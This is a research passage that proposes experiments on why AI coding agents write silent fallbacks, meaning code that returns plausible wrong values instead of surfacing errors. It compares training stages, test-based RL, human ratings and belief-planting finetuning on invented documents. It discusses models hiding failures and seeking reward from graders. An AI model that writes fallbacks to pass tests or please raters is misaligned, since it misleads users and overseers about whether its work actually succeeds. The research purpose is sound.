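| Family | Public checkpoints, in order of training | What the family could help to show |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Base, fine-tuning, DPO, RL | Whether RL without coding tests raises the rate (1B version) |
| OLMo 3 | Base, fine-tuning, DPO, RL | Whether a rise matches fallbacks in the published training data |
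| OLMo 3 RL-Zero | Base, RL | What RL does without earlier fine-tuning or preference training |
| Apertus 1.5 | RL comes before DPO | Whether a rise depends on the order of the stages |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | Base, fine-tuning, RL on human preferences, then RL on instructions, maths, code and software engineering | Whether the rate rises during RL on code in particular |
| Instella-MoE | Base, fine-tuning, DPO, RL | Whether the result holds in a 2026 model |

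*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is the most useful for this question because its developers ran RL on one kind of task at a time. The code stage runs the model's programs against tests. The next stage, software engineering, uses a reward model that doesn't run the code. If silent fallbacks rose only in the code stage, that would suggest that test-based rewards cause them, although the two stages also use different tasks, which could also explain the difference.

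Researchers would give every checkpoint the same few hundred tasks and then make something fail on purpose. For the shop's price function, they would replace the database with one that raises an error on every call. The function contains a silent fallback if the caller receives an ordinary-looking price instead of an exception or a clear error value. This method also catches backup algorithms and expressions like `prices.get(item_id, 0)`. Parris's scanner could add a count of swallowed exceptions, but its check for fallbacks is too rough to be the main measure.

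The base model is the hardest to compare fairly because it doesn't reliably follow requests. Researchers could give every checkpoint the opening lines of a file to complete, and also give the later checkpoints the same tasks as ordinary requests. Without a format shared by all checkpoints, a rise in silent fallbacks after fine-tuning might come from the change of format.

Early checkpoints are less skilled and write more programs that don't work, and researchers can't tell from a broken program how it would have handled the database error. Dropping those programs may leave mostly easy tasks for the weaker checkpoints. The researchers should report the rate of silent fallbacks for all tasks and for the tasks that every checkpoint solved.

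Several results would count against an explanation:

- If the base model writes as many fallbacks as the finished model, neither tests nor ratings added much to the rate in that family.
- If the rate doesn't rise during RL on code, that counts against rewards from tests, and against reward-seeking learned at that stage.
- If it doesn't rise during preference training, that counts against human ratings.
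- If it is close to the human rate until preference training or RL and then jumps, imitation can't explain the excess.
- If it rises on tasks where nothing blocks an honest solution, being stuck can't be the whole cause.

A jump in silent fallbacks during supervised fine-tuning would be only weak evidence for imitation, because the training examples might have come from an older model that already wrote them. Researchers could search OLMo 3's published fine-tuning data for fallbacks, but they might not be able to find out how the older model learned to write them.

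Studies of other behaviours suggest that fine-tuning deserves close attention. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven families of models in repeated cooperation games. Showing the models more past rounds lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after fine-tuning and 11 after preference training or RL. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied how well models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In the two models with a checkpoint for each training stage, the change in answers occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

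These results don't predict where fallbacks come from, because even two kinds of judgement can respond in opposite ways to the same training. Laubrock found that later training made models worse at judging authorship on average but improved several models' answers about whether negated statements were true.

### Repeating one RL run with different tests

Comparing published checkpoints shows when the rate of silent fallbacks changed, but everything else about the training also changed between stages. A more direct experiment would train several copies of one checkpoint with RL and vary only the tests or the sandbox.

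Repeating training runs is affordable with a small model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes rerunning the later training stages of OLMo 2 1B from the published starting points. The RL data consisted of maths problems and instructions with constraints, so a study of fallbacks would have to use coding tasks instead.

Four versions of the run would answer the main questions:

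| Version | Tests | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The project's usual tests | Some outside services are missing |
| Error tests | The usual tests, plus tests that require errors to surface on a quarter of the tasks | Some outside services are missing |
| Extra tests | The usual tests, plus an equal number of new tests of normal output | Some outside services are missing |
| Full sandbox | The usual tests | Every service works |

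If rewards from tests cause fallbacks, the ordinary version should raise the fallback rate above the starting checkpoint's, and the error tests should prevent the rise. The extra tests are a control, because adding tests of any kind could make wrong default values fail more often. If the full sandbox also prevents the rise, the missing services caused it.

If the ordinary version left the rate unchanged, that would count against the popular explanation, even if the error tests reduced the rate. The result would fit Cognition's weaker claim that ordinary tests don't discourage needless handlers. If all four versions raised the rate equally, something else about the RL would be responsible.

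*Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* points out that adding exceptions to a program requires knowing when its developers want them. A model can't guess that the shop wants a `DatabaseError` and not a `ValueError`, so the task instructions have to specify the exception. All four versions need the same wording, or the experiment would compare instructions as well as tests. The researchers should then measure fallbacks on new tasks that don't mention exceptions. Otherwise a low fallback rate might only show that the model follows instructions.

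Stricter tests also change how much the model learns. Fewer attempts pass, so in more groups every attempt fails, and the model learns nothing from those groups. The version trained with error tests might end with fewer fallbacks because it had barely changed from its starting point. Comparing the versions when they solve the same share of ordinary tasks, as well as after the same number of training steps, would help rule this out. Kevin's results can't settle the question, because Baronio and colleagues introduced stricter checks and a larger model at the same time.

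The same experiment can test the effect of difficulty. One copy would train on tasks that the starting checkpoint solves in about half its attempts, and another on tasks it solves in one of sixteen. If test-based rewards cause fallbacks, the copy trained on hard tasks should write more of them, because few honest solutions to those tasks pass the tests and compete with a fallback that does. Equal rates in the two copies would count against that mechanism.

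Researchers could train another copy of the model with a reward model in place of the tests. If its rate of silent fallbacks rose as much as in the ordinary version, the increase would not be specific to test-based rewards, and human ratings would remain a plausible cause. If the rate did not rise at all, that would be evidence against human ratings as a cause, at least for that reward model.

The researchers should also test each trained copy on tasks with and without an obstacle. If training with ordinary tests raised the rate of silent fallbacks only on tasks with an obstacle, that would support the idea that training teaches agents how to respond when they are stuck. A rise on tasks without an obstacle would show that agents don't have to be stuck to write silent fallbacks.

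### Asking raters to choose between matched programs

Parris's hypothesis assumes that raters punish a crash more heavily than a wrong result. Researchers can check this without training a model by writing two versions of a program that differ only in how they handle one error, then asking programmers which they prefer.

Whether the operation fails during the demonstration matters, and so does whether the rater can see the handler:

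| | Rater sees only the result | Rater also sees the code |
|---|---|---|
| The operation works | The results are identical, so each version should win half the time | Shows whether raters like the look of a handler |
| The operation fails | Shows whether raters prefer a false result to a crash | Shows whether that preference survives when raters can see the handler |

The human-ratings explanation predicts that raters will prefer the version with a fallback when the operation fails and they can't see the code. This preference should weaken when they can see what the handler does. If raters preferred the version that fails fast in every condition where the two differ, that would be strong evidence against the explanation. Reward models might still predict the raters' choices incorrectly, which researchers could test by having the models score the same pairs.

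The study would need about 194 independent choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% preference from an even split. One person's choices are not independent of each other, so it would need many raters rather than a few who each judge dozens of pairs.

The appearance of the error could easily distort the result. Python normally prints a long stack trace, which raters might reject because it is ugly. A third version that stops with a short, clear message, saying that the `product` table doesn't exist, would separate a dislike of crashes from a dislike of untidy output. The fallback value matters too, because raters are more likely to notice a lamp priced at 0 than one priced at 22.

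Raters who see many similar pairs may guess the experiment's purpose. Researchers can hide it by mixing in pairs that differ in other ways. They should also include people who do this work for AI companies, since careful volunteers may read more of the code than paid raters with a quota.

Even if raters strongly preferred code with fallbacks, that would show only that ratings could cause the habit. To test whether they do, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on choices by raters who saw the error handlers and another on choices by raters who didn't. If the two groups of raters clearly disagreed but both copies then wrote fallbacks equally often, that would count against the ratings explanation. The raters' choices alone can't count against the other explanations, because none of those depend on what raters prefer.

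### Giving a model opposite beliefs about tests and raters

The contrastive method of Højmark and colleagues could test whether a model writes fallbacks to score well with a grader, and whether that grader is an automatic test or a human rater. Researchers would give one copy of the model invented documents in which automatic tests reward fallbacks and human raters reward code that fails fast, and give another copy documents in which the reverse is true.

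This comparison has a blind spot. Suppose that learning that tests favour fallbacks raises the log-odds of writing one by t, and learning that tests oppose them lowers the log-odds by t. Let h be the same quantity for human raters. The log-odds then change by t − h in one copy and by h − t in the other, so

gap = 2(t − h)

If t and h are both 1, the gap is 0, the same as for a model that ignores both graders. To tell these cases apart, the researchers need more pairs of copies that set each grader against an authority the model has little reason to obey, as Højmark and colleagues did with an invented European law. If that authority has no influence, these comparisons give 2t and 2h separately.

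A model may also not distinguish between the two kinds of grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that the categories in their documents may not match the model's own. A model with a single concept of "the grader" could blend the documents about tests with those about raters. The researchers should first ask each copy what tests reward and what raters reward, then check whether it recalls those facts while programming.

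Those checks matter most when an experiment finds no effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their training method and documents many times before they got reliable results. They say that if they applied the method to a new model and saw no change, they couldn't tell whether the model ignored its grader or the setup had failed. A model with a known preference for one grader, trained and tested the same way, would help distinguish these cases.

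The finetuning could also change behaviour by accident. Thousands of documents about error handling might make a model consider exceptions more often, whichever side the documents favour. Comparing these models with a copy finetuned on documents about an unrelated choice, such as single or double quotation marks, would reveal this effect.

If the copies recalled the documents but still wrote fallbacks at the same rate in every comparison, that would be evidence against reward-seeking. If the rate changed with their beliefs about raters but not with their beliefs about tests, that would be evidence against the version in which the model is trying to pass tests. Neither result would be evidence against habits learned from tests, ratings or imitation, since a habit doesn't depend on current beliefs. This method also can't rule out the stuck-agent explanation unless some tasks contain an obstacle.

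The method would be most informative on the checkpoints from the repeated RL runs. If training with ordinary tests raised both the fallback rate and the model's sensitivity to beliefs about tests, reward-seeking would be a plausible link between them. If only the fallback rate rose, the model would more likely have learned fallbacks as a habit.

### How many tasks and how many runs

Suppose one checkpoint writes a silent fallback on 20% of tasks and another on 30%. The number of tasks that each needs is

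n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Putting in 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25 gives

n = (1.200 + 0.512)² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 293.2

so each checkpoint needs 294 tasks. A difference between 20% and 40% needs only 82 tasks per checkpoint, while one between 20% and 25% needs about 1,100.

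Giving both checkpoints the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. If 15% of the tasks gain a fallback between the checkpoints and 5% lose one, about 155 shared tasks are enough. The reduction is smaller if more tasks gain a fallback and more lose one.

Repeated attempts at one task are a poor substitute for more tasks, because their results tend to be correlated. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports five runs by each agent on each of 50 tasks. On 19 of those tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and was wrong every time. When an agent failed a task this consistently, its patches were also much more alike than on tasks with mixed results. If there are m attempts per task and their results have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the total number of attempts divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With an illustrative ρ of 0.6, 295 attempts (five at each of 59 tasks) are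 equivalent to only about 87 independent attempts.

Even with 10,000 tasks, researchers can't tell from a single training run how much the result depends on chance in that run. RL starts from random samples, and a fallback that happens to be rewarded early may affect the rest of training. Suppose the final rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across runs with different random seeds. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 7 points from chance in training alone, so a 10-point gap would be weak evidence. With 294 tasks per run, the researchers would need about six runs of each version for 80% power to detect a gap of that size.

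This affects the repeated RL experiment most, but it also limits what researchers can learn by comparing published checkpoints. They can establish when one model's fallback rate rose, but to claim that a training stage usually raises it, they need several model families, each counted once. Liu, Du and colleagues counted families this way and found that the effect of a longer history was stronger after later training in six of seven. If the effect were equally likely to strengthen or weaken, it would strengthen in at least six of seven families about 6% of the time.

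### Instructions against fallbacks

Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish instructions against this habit. OpenAI's recommended prompt for Codex bans fallbacks and tells the agent not to return early on invalid input without logging it or notifying someone. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample prompt that tells Claude not to add error handling, fallbacks or validation "for scenarios that can't happen", and to validate only at the edges of a system, such as user input and outside services.

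Neither company reports a measured effect for its rule. OpenAI says it tuned the whole prompt on internal evaluations of qualities such as correctness and completeness, but doesn't say what the line about fallbacks contributed. Goedecke passed on a claim, without figures, that repeating a ban in the prompt helps.

In *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of whether coding agents follow instructions, agents broke rules that forbid or limit something in 20.8% of 8,443 cases. If agents followed a ban on fallbacks about as often, the ban would remove most fallbacks but not all. They might follow it less often, because many of the rules in that test may forbid things that agents rarely do anyway.

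Researchers could measure the effect simply by running the same tasks with the rule, without it, and with an unrelated rule of similar length in its place. They would have to keep the rest of the prompt the same, because other lines may also affect fallbacks. For example, OpenAI's prompt also tells the agent to persist until it has finished the task and to make reasonable assumptions about missing details. An agent without a database password might treat invented prices as a reasonable assumption. However, the prompt also allows the agent to end a session with "an explicit blocker plus a targeted question".

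The researchers should also check whether the programs improve, because a model could obey the rule by removing handlers the program needs. *Confident and Wrong* describes two safeguards that act before an agent edits code, and neither raised the share of problems the agents solved.

Even a large effect wouldn't show where the habit came from. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports a similar case involving a related skill, predicting what happens when a program raises an exception. GPT-5.2 scored only about 15% at first, and about 81% after the researchers added an example and an instruction to consider exceptions. The model's weights were the same both times, so the prompt must have brought out an ability the model already had, but the improvement doesn't show which stage of training had provided it.

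Telling a model not to write silent fallbacks would not show why it writes them. Whether it learned them from tutorials, tests or ratings, it has also seen code that fails fast, and the instruction can make that style more likely. A reward-seeking model should also obey if it expects graders to check whether it followed the user's instructions. Disobedience would not separate the explanations either, because any of these sources could create a habit strong enough to survive an instruction.

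Anthropic puts its rule about fallbacks under "Overeagerness", next to advice against extra files and unnecessary abstractions, and describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as prone to such overengineering. It gives separate advice on models that focus too heavily on passing tests. An unneeded abstraction doesn't help a program pass tests, so this grouping fits padding learned from ratings or fine-tuning slightly better than it fits test-based rewards. But it shows only how Anthropic classifies the habit, and the company may have grouped the advice for users' convenience.

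### When causes combine

All these experiments could succeed and still not produce a fixed share of blame for each cause. Suppose a base model writes fallbacks on 5% of tasks. Fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a fallback by 4.75, and RL on tests multiplies them by 4. The final rate is 50% in either order, but the order changes how much each stage seems to add:

| Order of training | Rate after one stage | Final rate | Added by fine-tuning | Added by RL |
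|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then RL | 20% | 50% | 15 points | 30 points |
| RL, then fine-tuning | 17% | 50% | 33 points | 12 points |

Measured in percentage points, RL accounts for two-thirds of the increase when it comes last and just over a quarter when it comes first. Its effect on the odds is the same in either order, and its share of the increase in log-odds is 47%. A study that reports only percentage points could therefore attribute most of the increase to whichever stage came last.

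In real training, the order of fine-tuning and RL probably changes their effects, because RL can reinforce only the fallbacks that a model already writes. If a model writes a fallback in 1% of attempts, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one. If fine-tuning has already raised the rate to 20%, about 97% of groups do, so the same tests would have far more fallbacks to reward.

Fine-tuning after RL might also replace the habit of writing silent fallbacks with a new style, or strengthen it if the examples come from a model with the same habit. Comparing Apertus 1.5 with OLMo 3 might give a first indication of whether the order of the training stages matters, but the two families differ in many other ways.

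A better experiment would fine-tune some copies of a model on examples with fallbacks and others on the same examples rewritten to fail fast. Half of each group would then go through RL with ordinary tests, and the other half through RL with tests that require errors to surface. With six runs for each of the four combinations, the experiment would need 24 runs.

Suppose the average rate were 50% after fallback-filled examples and ordinary tests, and 10% after each of the other three combinations. A developer could then remove the whole 40-point excess by changing either the examples or the tests, whichever was easier. The excess would require both causes, so attributing 60% of it to one and 40% to the other would be meaningless.
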